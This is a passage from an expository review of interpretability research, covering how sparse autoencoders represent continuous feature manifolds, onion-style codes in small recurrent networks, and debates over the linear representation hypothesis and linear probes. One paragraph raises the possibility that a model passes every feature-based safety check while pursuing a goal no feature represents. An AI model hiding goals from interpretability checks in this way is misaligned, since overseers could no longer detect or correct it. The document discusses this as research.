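If the days are discrete states, a dictionary with one latent per day can be faithful to the model. Each mention of a day needs only one of the seven latents, and a lower value of that latent can represent the uncertainty that moves activations inwards along a spoke. The one-dimensional assumption then holds for the days of the week, although there are seven features rather than the one the plot suggests. The angles between the latents' decoder directions show that Tuesday is next to Wednesday, though the latents' values don't. The clustering method used these angles to find the circle.

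If the ring is continuous, the same seven latents split one feature into pieces. Suppose their directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, and the model represents a moment halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Using only the Tuesday latent leaves a squared error of 0.19. Using both latents at about 0.55 reconstructs the activation exactly, but the code then looks the same as the code for a text that mentions both days. No single latent's value gives the position on the circle, which is the quantity the model would be using.

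Adding latents would not solve this. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten latents on a synthetic circle, their directions spread out around the circle, and no set of positions was more natural than another. A larger dictionary would divide the circle more finely, but no number of latents would be the correct one.

The evidence favours one latent per day of the week. A sparse autoencoder learns from activations that occur in practice. At the names of the days, these activations form seven clusters once the shift from the surrounding text is removed. That shift is common to all seven days, so it belongs to other latents in the dictionary.

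The days of the week are an unusually favourable case for discrete latents because the language has exactly seven names for them. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, where a model is more likely to represent values between the named ones.

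## How dictionaries represent continuous quantities

A dictionary can give each of the seven weekdays its own latent, but a quantity such as line length, temperature or date can take so many closely spaced values that one latent per value would be impractical. Each latent has only one decoder direction, so a standard sparse autoencoder has to describe such a quantity with several latents at once.

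### Counting characters in a line

Many texts break their lines at a fixed width, such as 50 characters. To predict a line break, a language model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input is a list of tokens, which doesn't include these numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes them. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

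They examined the model with a crosscoder of 10 million latents and averaged each latent's activity at every character count. For ten latents, the activity rose and fell smoothly with the count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts, two of the ten were active, and latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. Place cells in the brain work similarly, since each is active in one part of an animal's surroundings.

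Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in three dimensions. Six dimensions contained 95% of the curve's variation. The model therefore does not seem to store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. Reconstructions from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

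The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. Erasing the subspace it occupies raised the prediction loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the prompt ended 42 characters into a 50-character line. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions.

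### Comparing position with line width

The model represents the width of the previous line on a second curve, at the newline token. It compares this width with the current count using attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head attends more strongly to an earlier token when the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each token, is larger. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that twist the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product is therefore largest when the line is almost full, whatever its width.

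A circle shows why this requires more than one dimension. Suppose the model stores count i at angle iθ and width w at angle wθ, with θ small enough that the values don't wrap around. Rotating the count by a further 5θ gives the dot product

cos((i + 5 − w)θ)

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. If the model stored each number as a length along one direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × w, which has no peak where i is close to w. A single direction would also need very long vectors for high counts to keep 150 positions distinguishable.

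One attention head isn't precise enough, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the values. Near the end of the model, it represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary derived from averaged activations predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

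This is better evidence for a continuous representation than the disputed circle of weekdays, because the model uses the same rotation to compare counts and widths over the whole range.

### Two descriptions of the count

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The count can be read from which latents are active and how strongly, or from the position on the curve. The comparison of the count with the line width can likewise be described as a long list of interactions between latents or as a single rotation. They call the extra length of the description in terms of latents a "complexity tax", because that description may be correct but is needlessly complicated.

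The researchers nevertheless needed the latents to find the curve. They had first tried to understand the task with probes and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They used the latents to identify the right quantities. Fitting a curve also requires labelling every token with the value of the quantity, which is easy for a character count but hard for a concept without an obvious scale.

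Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, whereas a larger dictionary might cut the curve into ever smaller pieces if latents merely sampled it. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, fixes where the ranges fall. Some latents did split by other properties of the line. Of three that were active at about 20 to 45 characters, one responded at any line width, one responded more strongly on wide lines, and one responded more strongly near the end of the line.

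### Why training favours more pieces

A curved, low-dimensional shape is called a manifold, and covering it with latents that are each active on one stretch is called tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle, using an L1 penalty. The loss kept falling slightly as they raised the number of latents from 4 to 8 to 24, although four are enough to reconstruct every point.

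A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Place the latents at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly, but the sum of their entries is smaller if they are close together. With four latents, the point at 45 degrees needs two entries of 0.71, which sum to 1.41. A latent pointing straight at it would need only an entry of 1. More latents also help if only one may be active at a time:

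| Latents around the circle | Average L1 penalty, exact reconstruction | Average squared error, one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Dalili and Mahdavi prove more general versions of both effects. If a feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of any dimension and the L1 penalty is not too large, adding a new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the best achievable loss, even when the existing directions already span it. They also prove that if a feature fills d dimensions and only k latents can be active, with k less than d, the number of latents needed for an error of at most ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). With one active latent, halving the error therefore doubles this lower bound for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere in three dimensions. When k reaches d, d latents are enough. Neither result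 proves that training a TopK autoencoder must lead to tiling.

Tiling can reduce the number of features a dictionary finds, because a latent used for a common manifold is unavailable for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues modelled training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If the benefit of extra tiles declines more slowly than the frequency of successive features, most latents tile the manifold. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

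They leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, and one of their experiments suggests they may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, adding latents soon stopped helping. The shape of ReLU's receptive fields probably explains this. A flat boundary that cuts a narrow arc from a circle of radius 1 misses a circle of radius 0.5 and cuts an arc of more than 120 degrees from a circle of radius 2. Features in language models often vary in strength, as in GPT-2's cone of weekdays, so points at varying distances may be the more realistic case. But TopK's wedge-shaped receptive fields don't have this problem, so the finding may not apply to TopK.

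### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

Each p is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the model's many manifolds contribute at any one token. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The formula is a working assumption, not a claim about real networks. A manifold usually spans more dimensions than it has itself. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but spans a two-dimensional plane.

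Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In one, called capture, a small group of latents spans the space the manifold occupies, and the same group is active at every point. For a circle of radius 1, two perpendicular latents with the code (cos θ, sin θ) are enough.

In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold. Twelve latents could point at 0, 30, 60 degrees and so on, with only the nearest one active. A point at 40 degrees activates the latent at 30 degrees, which leaves a squared error of 0.03.

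In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at each point. With the same twelve directions, the point at 30 degrees might activate the five latents from −30 to 90 degrees, each at a strength of 0.27. Together they reconstruct the point exactly, but the latent at 30 degrees could have done so alone. As the point moves around the circle, latents gradually become active and then inactive.

| | Latents used for the circle | Active at one point | Which latents fire together |
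|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | 2 | Both, always |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | None |
| Dilution | 12 | 5 | Nearby ones, but not opposite ones |

Two latents can capture a circle centred on the origin only if their activations can be negative, because the coordinate cos θ is negative on half of the circle. Most encoders don't produce negative activations, so they need at least three latents, with directions that surround the origin. AbsTopK has signed latents, so it could capture the circle with two. An ordinary encoder could also use two if the circle's centre were far enough from the origin for both coordinates to stay positive.

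Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture occurs under four conditions. The manifold must lie in a flat space of k dimensions, and the dictionary must contain k latents that span exactly that space. The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error on the manifold must be small. An ideal sparse encoder then describes the whole manifold with those k latents, to within an error proportional to the reconstruction error.

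For a circle, k is 2, so the similarity must be below 1/3, which puts any two directions at least 70 degrees apart. The twelve tiling latents are spaced only 30 degrees apart, so they fail this condition. The theorem therefore assumes a dictionary that doesn't tile, and doesn't show that training will find one. It also replaces the trained encoder with an iterative search that allows negative entries.

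### A test with 48 known shapes

To see what sparse autoencoders learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25.

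The test for capture is limited to as many latents as the dimensions the manifold occupies. A circle occupies two, so the test keeps the two latents whose decoder directions best account for the circle's contribution to the activations, sets all others to zero, and measures how much of that contribution is still explained. Scores were highest near k = 4. At low k, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and at high k the autoencoders showed dilution.

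The peak at k = 4 can't mean that the manifolds are fully captured. Each of the 48 manifolds occupies one to four dimensions, about 2.6 on average, so capturing four at once would take about ten active latents. The evidence for a decline at lower k also comes from a single setting, k = 3. In a separate analysis of which latents fire together, groups matching the true manifolds were clearest at k of about 8 to 16, which is more consistent with the estimate of ten.

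Dalili and Mahdavi also found that features are split across more latents when fewer latents can be active at once. They built synthetic activations from features that each occupied a known subspace, then counted how many TopK latents were needed to make up 90% of the code's contribution to a feature's subspace. Lowering L0, the number of active latents, from 64 to 32 raised this count from about 32 to 647 for 16-dimensional features, but it stayed near 8 for four-dimensional features.

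### Years, colours and temperature in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled templates such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with many values and plotted the activations at the last token. The activations for temperatures and ages lay along lines, those for years along a helix, and those for colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they moved an activation gradually between the averages for neighbouring values, the model's predictions, such as its choice of words for temperature, changed smoothly.

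Five kinds of autoencoder were trained on this layer: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the ReLU versions had a target L0 of 64, 128 or 256. The main analysis included only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

The autoencoders did not capture the manifolds compactly. On average across manifolds and autoencoders, adding latents kept increasing the share of a manifold that the code explained, even well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Each latent reconstructed one patch of the shape, and many patches overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders are in this regime, called dilution.

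For example, some latents for years responded to the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. This may be a sensible description of how the model processes a year rather than a failure to find the helix. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into its first three digits and its last, so the final token, where Bhalla and colleagues measured the activation, is a single digit.

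### What good reconstruction preserves

Bhalla and colleagues point out that tiling does not by itself destroy information. If the reconstruction is accurate, the code must still contain the manifold's geometry, though it may not organise that geometry in a readable way.

This reply holds only if the autoencoder accurately reconstructs the particular manifold. An autoencoder that explains 85% of the total variance could still fail to capture a low-variance manifold, because any single concept contributes little to the total.

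A code that preserves the geometry can also be awkward to use. Someone who inspects only a latent for years ending in 7 can't see the helix. Steering with one latent also tends to push the activation off the manifold. On the circle of radius 1, adding one unit of the latent at 90 degrees to the point at 0 degrees gives (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees but lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why steering with single latents is often unreliable, and that tiling may also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs.

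### Regrouping the latents

If a dictionary has broken a manifold into pieces, researchers can try to put them back together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by clustering latents with similar decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they fire, using an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a pattern of active latents is then

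P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. Fitting the model to the codes gives each latent a number hᵢ that accounts for how often it fires, and each pair a coupling Jᵢⱼ. The coupling is positive if the two latents tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if the other latents fully explain their relationship. For example, latents for the Eiffel Tower and French wine may both fire in texts about France. If a third latent represents France, their direct coupling could be close to zero.

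Capture produces positive couplings within a group, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore groups latents by coupling strength and ignores the sign. It then checks that each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions, because latents can exclude each other without belonging to the same manifold. For example, latents for commas and surnames exclude each other because a token is seldom both.

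Decoder similarity can miss groups of latents that together represent a continuous quantity. Two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular, like two unrelated latents. If twelve latents tile the circle evenly, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87, but opposite ones have −1. Clustering can sometimes still group all twelve by linking each latent to its neighbours, which may be why it worked for weekdays. It might also work for character counts, where neighbouring latents have similar directions. If only a few latents cover the manifold, neighbours may not be similar enough to link.

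Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on latents for colours, days and temperature in Llama. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, while decoder similarity did not separate them. But they tested only three latents per concept, which they had selected using labels, and the results give no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

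The Ising method, applied without labels to a BatchTopK autoencoder, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These results don't show how many manifolds the method misses or how many of its groups are spurious. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of regrouping unreliable because latents with mixed roles obscure the pattern of couplings. It works worst in dilution, where they found the Llama autoencoders.

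### Subspace-aware autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi build the grouping into the autoencoder by making each unit a group of decoder directions. The encoder computes a vector for each group, keeps the groups with the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates within an active group can be negative and have no sparsity penalty. A group with two coordinates can therefore represent a whole circle as (cos θ, sin θ), and training does not favor adding tiles.

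All groups have the same width, but features may need different numbers of dimensions. A further penalty on the nuclear norm of the product of each group's encoder and decoder matrices shrinks the dimensions that the group doesn't need. On synthetic data, this lowered the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above 1. Groups matched to eight-dimensional features kept an effective dimension of 7.9. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses exactly one group. The proof does not cover activations that contain several features.

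In Mistral 7B, the average codes for the twelve months formed a complete ring, in calendar order, inside one group. Groups also identified particular values better than ordinary latents did. On GPT-2 Small, classifiers used either the code of one six-dimensional group or the codes of up to six ordinary latents to predict which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which weekday. Accuracy was 86.2% with the group and 68.9% with latents from BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary autoencoders.

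Steering tests on Mistral showed that the groups influence the model's output. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Adding a month vector to other prompts raised it from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. These tests don't show that the position on the ring matters, because they changed whether the model output a month name, not which month it output.

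The design assumes that a feature fits within one group of the chosen width and that a fixed number of groups is enough for each token. A group can still contain more than one feature. For example, one GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied separate regions. The coordinates within a group have no guaranteed meaning, so someone still has to plot the codes and interpret the shape.

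### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the mathematical form of the latent. An ordinary encoder starts from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, whereas theirs uses weighted sums of products of pairs of entries. In the simplest version, a latent's value is (w·x)², which is large when x points strongly along w in either direction. A composite latent adds or subtracts several such squares. For a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, a single latent can compute

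z = (u₁·x)² + (u₂·x)²

The latent's value equals the squared radius at every point of the circle, so one latent detects the whole manifold. The value doesn't give the angle, but projecting the activation onto the latent's plane does. The latent's weights define that plane, so latents don't need to be regrouped.

The autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, instead of x. Dooms and colleagues trained it with 8,192 latents on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. Composite latents reconstructed this table better than single squares in every layer tested, and unrestricted combinations did better still. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while unrestricted latents typically spread over many dimensions and were harder to interpret.

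The bilinear autoencoders also beat a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 in most layers, after a correction for their different targets. The comparison doesn't hold the number of active latents equal, because TopK limits that number for each token, while the bilinear autoencoders use a penalty that encourages each latent to be selective.

Many of the latents look meaningful when plotted. One arranged uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. But the evidence that the model uses such shapes is weaker than for the character count, because Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

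One drawback of using products is that the autoencoder can't distinguish opposite directions, because x and −x have the same table of products. It would therefore confuse unrelated features stored in opposite directions, like those in Elhage and colleagues' toy network.

Second, features that add in x don't simply add in xxᵀ. If x = a + b, then

xxᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ

and the last two terms depend on the combination of features. With 30 equally strong, perpendicular features, the terms that belong to single features make up only 1/30 of the squared size of the table. Accurate reconstruction may therefore require latents that represent combinations.

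### What each design assumes

SpaDE, the encoder based on distance, can place prototypes along a curve, but Bhalla and colleagues show that this approach fails when an activation is the sum of points on two manifolds. Each prototype then marks one combination of positions, so covering two circles with twelve positions each would take 144 prototypes, compared with only 24 latents whose contributions add. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the main tests.

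| Design | What represents a circle | How to read the position | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Several latents, usually overlapping | From which latents are active and how strongly | Every feature is a single direction |
| SpaDE | Prototypes along the curve | From the nearest prototypes | Manifolds don't combine within one activation |
| Subspace-aware SAE | One group | From the coordinates inside the group | Each feature fits within one group of fixed width |
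| Bilinear autoencoder | One composite latent | By projecting the activation onto the latent's plane | Squared strength within a small subspace identifies a concept, whatever its sign |

Of the two newer designs, only the subspace-aware code gives the position on the circle, but its groups all have the same maximum width. Composite bilinear latents can differ in dimension, but their values show only that the activation lies on the circle. Neither paper tests its design on a quantity like the character count, where researchers already know both the curve and the computation that uses it.

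## Whether concepts have to be directions

Curved features such as the character count still combine by addition, so a dictionary can describe them if it has enough directions. Some small recurrent networks pose a harder problem because they store several items along the same direction and tell them apart by magnitude. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports this code in networks that had learned to repeat a sequence of tokens. The paper calls it an onion representation because the network has to peel off one item before it can read the next.

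### One direction, several sizes

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, the state. Csordás and colleagues illustrate the onion code with a toy model that adds the first token's vector to the state at scale 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on. Suppose tokens A and B have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The sequence B, A, B then produces the state

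1·B + 0.4·A + 0.16·B = 0.4·A + 1.16·B

To repeat the sequence, the model outputs the token with the largest total, which is B, and subtracts 1·B. This leaves 0.4·A + 0.16·B, so the next output is A. Subtracting 0.4·A leaves 0.16·B, and the last output is B.

Each scale has to be less than half the previous one, or later tokens could outweigh an earlier one. With a factor of 0.6, the sequence A, B, B, B would give A a total of 1 and B a total of about 1.18, so the model would start with the wrong token.

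The scales record the order, which a plain sum of the tokens' vectors would lose. Klindt and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, the binding problem, in which adding directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same vector whichever shape is blue. The onion code needs only 30 directions, one for each possible token. A network could also record the order by using a separate direction for every token at every position, but with sequences of up to nine tokens that would take 270 directions, and the smallest networks had states of only 48 or 64 numbers.

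### How a dictionary misreads the code

A dictionary with one latent per token would reconstruct the toy model's states exactly, using few latents. For the sequence B, A, B, its code is 0.4 for A and 1.16 for B. Someone who reads a latent's value as the strength of a concept would conclude that the state is mostly about B and slightly about A. Only someone who knows the scales could recover the order of the tokens from these values.

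No other latent could reliably report that A came second. The table gives A's total for every way of placing it in a sequence of three:

| Positions of A | Total for A | Is A second? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Third | 0.16 | No |
| Second | 0.40 | Yes |
| Second and third | 0.56 | Yes |
| First | 1.00 | No |
| First and third | 1.16 | No |
| First and second | 1.40 | Yes |
| All three | 1.56 | Yes |

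The answer changes three times as the total grows, so no single cutoff works. Taking B into account doesn't help, because in sequences made only of A and B the two totals always add up to 1.56. A ReLU latent fails here for the same reason it couldn't isolate the middle of three magnitudes on a line.

Matching pursuit comes closer to what the network does, because it also finds one item at a time and subtracts it. But it would remove all 1.16 of B in one step, merging the first token with the third.

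Steering would also go wrong. Doubling A's latent from 0.4 to 0.8 should make the state "more about A", but the model would output B, A, A, because enough of A would remain after the second step to outweigh the last B.

A missing token can have almost no effect on the squared error. The ninth token's scale is about 0.0007, so leaving it out adds less than a millionth to the error, whereas leaving out the first adds about 1, even though both tokens count equally in the task.

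### The interventions

Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. All of them learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of test sequences without a mistake.

The researchers first expected each position to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from a different sequence and checked whether the network's output changed at that position alone. Next they repeated the test for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

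Both tests failed on the smallest networks. In those networks, the gates that control how much of each new token enters the state closed gradually and all together, which suggested that each successive token was stored at a smaller scale. The researchers therefore learned one vector per token and one scale per position. To replace a token, they subtracted the old token's vector from the new one's, multiplied the result by that position's scale, and added it to the state.

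| Size of state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed the parameters that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy at size 64 fell from 87% to 21%.

The last column alone doesn't show that a network uses the onion code, since the method also works on large networks with separate subspaces. The evidence that the small networks use it is that the other two methods fail on them. But those methods could have failed because the search for subspaces doesn't work in small states. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling impossible. The method for pairs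 succeeded on these networks 95% of the time at size 64 but only 18% at size 48, so the check is convincing only at size 64.

Attempts to read the state led to the same conclusion. At size 64, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence in 1% of cases, and a small neural network that predicted all the tokens at once did so in 4%. A probe that found one token at a time, subtracting each at the right scale before looking for the next, recovered the sequence in 97%.

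Nobody has shown that transformers use the onion code. Csordás and colleagues think it could arise in them, because language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this. Two reasons to doubt it are that the code gives access to tokens only in a fixed order and that the larger GRUs did not need it. A transformer has even less use for it in this task, because attention lets it look back at earlier tokens. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion code only for GRUs in its table of evidence.

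### The weak claim and the strong claim

The linear representation hypothesis has a weak form, that some features are directions, and a strong form, that all of them are. What the onion code refutes depends on which form is meant. Lee and colleagues credit the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith with drawing this distinction in 2024. If the strong form is true, everything a model computes is an operation on directions.

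Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for concepts including sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. In many cases, changing the activation along the direction also changed the model's behaviour.

Smith's main argument against the strong form is that a system can act on knowledge without any internal part that stands for it. A chess program may prefer one move to another because a deep search scored it higher. The program has to register the choice somewhere, but it needn't have a variable for the reason. It also doesn't need an explicit rule for how knights move, because many small computations can together produce legal moves. If using a rule always meant consulting a representation of it, using that representation would take another rule, and so on without end, so the system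 must at some point act without consulting a representation.

If Smith is right, even a perfect dictionary would not fully describe a model. Some researchers have hoped to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one. A model could pass every check and still pursue a goal that none of its features represents, much as a bacterium pursues reproduction without representing it.

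The argument shows that the strong form could fail, but it doesn't identify a mechanism in a language model where it does. Defenders can also reply that the features exist but mean nothing to people, in which case a shortage of readable latents wouldn't refute the strong form. Smith answers that a mechanism would count as a counterexample if it had a clear function but didn't break down into operations on directions. The onion code fits that description, though only in small GRUs.

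Another defence is to widen the definition of a feature. Olah did this to include circles, by requiring features to behave linearly rather than to have a single dimension. The wider definition still excludes the onion code, because scaling up a vector in that code represents a different position rather than more of the same thing.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews reasons to expect directions in transformers. Transformers rely on weighted sums, and they repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, which should favour codes that don't depend on length. The rescaling argument is weaker against an onion code, because rescaling 0.4·A + 1.16·B doesn't change the ratio between A and B. The successful peeling probe itself rescaled the state before reading each token.

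The same review concludes that the strong claim is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. However, its version of the claim also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled, which makes it easier to refute than Smith's.

### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can't be proved wrong, because it claims only that some features are directions. If someone finds a feature that isn't one, a defender can say the claim never covered it. The hypothesis is now routinely used to justify linear methods. The survey counts two new papers that mentioned it by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis without testing it.

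They address this by limiting each claim to one feature and fixing the model, the location inside it, the definition of the feature, and the data.

Whether a concept appears to be a direction can depend on how researchers define it. Probes of a model trained on records of the board game Othello were right only 62% to 75% of the time when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy reached 99% when they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Results can also depend on the test data. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the problems in an analogy test but less than 30% in a larger one.

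Lee and colleagues also separate two claims about a feature:

- *Formation.* Some weighted sum of the activation predicts the feature, with an average error below a tolerance chosen in advance.
- *Use.* Changing that representation changes the model's output in the way that a real change in the feature would.

The GRUs show why this precision helps. Here the location is the final state, the feature is the full sequence of tokens, and the data are random sequences. At size 1,024, a linear probe recovers 99% of sequences and swapping subspaces changes the output as predicted, so both claims hold. At size 64, the probe recovers 1%, so formation fails. "Recurrent networks store sequences linearly" is therefore neither true nor false unless the size is specified. At size 128, the probe recovers 31%, and the answer depends on the tolerance.

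Lee and colleagues list the circle of weekdays as a counterexample to the hypothesis, but it passes their own test of formation. A straight line can separate each of the seven points on the circle from the other six, so a linear classifier can name the day. The representation fails only if the feature has to be a single number along one direction, and their formula leaves that choice to whoever specifies the feature.

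### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe measures formation in this sense. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this test is too easy to pass for a pass to be much evidence of how a model organises information.

Their argument starts from untrained networks, where random weights make each unit compute an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. With enough of these functions, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth quantity, so a linear probe can succeed even though the network has learned nothing. Garg and colleagues had left open the question of when features can be read linearly from a representation that isn't itself linear, and wide random networks are one such case.

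A probe can recover a factor perfectly yet miss much of how the activation depends on it. Suppose a factor z is equally often −1, 0 or 1, and the activation is (z, 3z²), so the activations lie on a curve. A probe that reads only the first number recovers z perfectly. But the first number has a variance of 0.67 and the second a variance of 2, so only a quarter of the activation's variance is linear in z.

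Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which the activation is a weighted sum of the chosen factors plus a small remainder. They propose three tests that such a model should pass:

- *Reverse prediction.* How much of the activation's variance can a linear function of the factors explain?
- *Concentration.* Are the directions in which activations vary most linear functions of the factors?
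- *Transfer.* Does a probe trained on one kind of input work on another?

A low score counts against a linear world model of those factors, but a high score doesn't prove one.

They first tried the tests on small networks that received a scrambled version of two known numbers. At widths of about 100 units or more, probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from both untrained and trained networks. But in reverse prediction at a width of 1,024, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variance in untrained networks and 78% in trained ones. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the figure for trained networks to 99%, although the probe's score was already perfect without it.

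A more realistic test used 10,000 scenes of people and animals in each of two visual styles, with a probe trained to read their positions from the vision model DINOv3. The probe explained 88% of the variance in position with the trained model and 33% with an untrained copy. Tuning the probe raised the result for the untrained copy to 66%. At this size, randomness doesn't yet explain the probe's success, particularly for the small animals, which the probe mostly failed to locate with the untrained copy.

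In the reverse direction, the positions explained 18% of the variance in the trained model's activations and 2% in the untrained model's. Twelve factors can explain only part of the variance in activations that vary in many directions. In one of the styles, the trained model reached 35% of that maximum and the untrained one 5%. When the researchers trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, its correlation with true position fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

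Results on photographs of faces were similar, but results on three standard sets of simple images were mixed. On two of them, the probe did better on the trained model, while reverse prediction did better on the untrained one. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the largest gave the best probe results, and the positions accounted for the smallest share of its variance.

None of this refutes the linear representation hypothesis, because a linear world model is a much stronger condition. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent, equally strong features, each with its own perpendicular direction. All of them are linear, yet any 12 explain only 1.2% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests underrate weak, sparse and superposed features, which are the ones sparse autoencoders are meant to find. They also tested only vision models.

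A high probe score needs a comparison with the score from an untrained network of the same design. A low score doesn't show that the information is missing, since the small GRUs held the whole sequence even though a linear probe recovered almost none of it.

### Why training might produce directions

Smith's argument and the onion code show that networks don't have to represent concepts as directions. The best theoretical reason to expect directions anyway comes from identifiability, the study of when a learned representation must match the hidden factors behind the data. Klindt and colleagues build on a theorem that Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*.

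Suppose hidden factors z, such as an object's colour and position, produce an image through some complicated process. A network turns the image into a representation y and then uses weighted sums of y to predict the image's class. The theorem assumes that z is a point on a sphere and that each class c forms a cluster around a vector v_c. If the classes are equally common, the true probability of class c is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ measures how tight the clusters are. The network's predicted probability is proportional to exp(w_c·y), where w_c holds its weights for that class. At the lowest possible loss the two agree, so for any pair of classes

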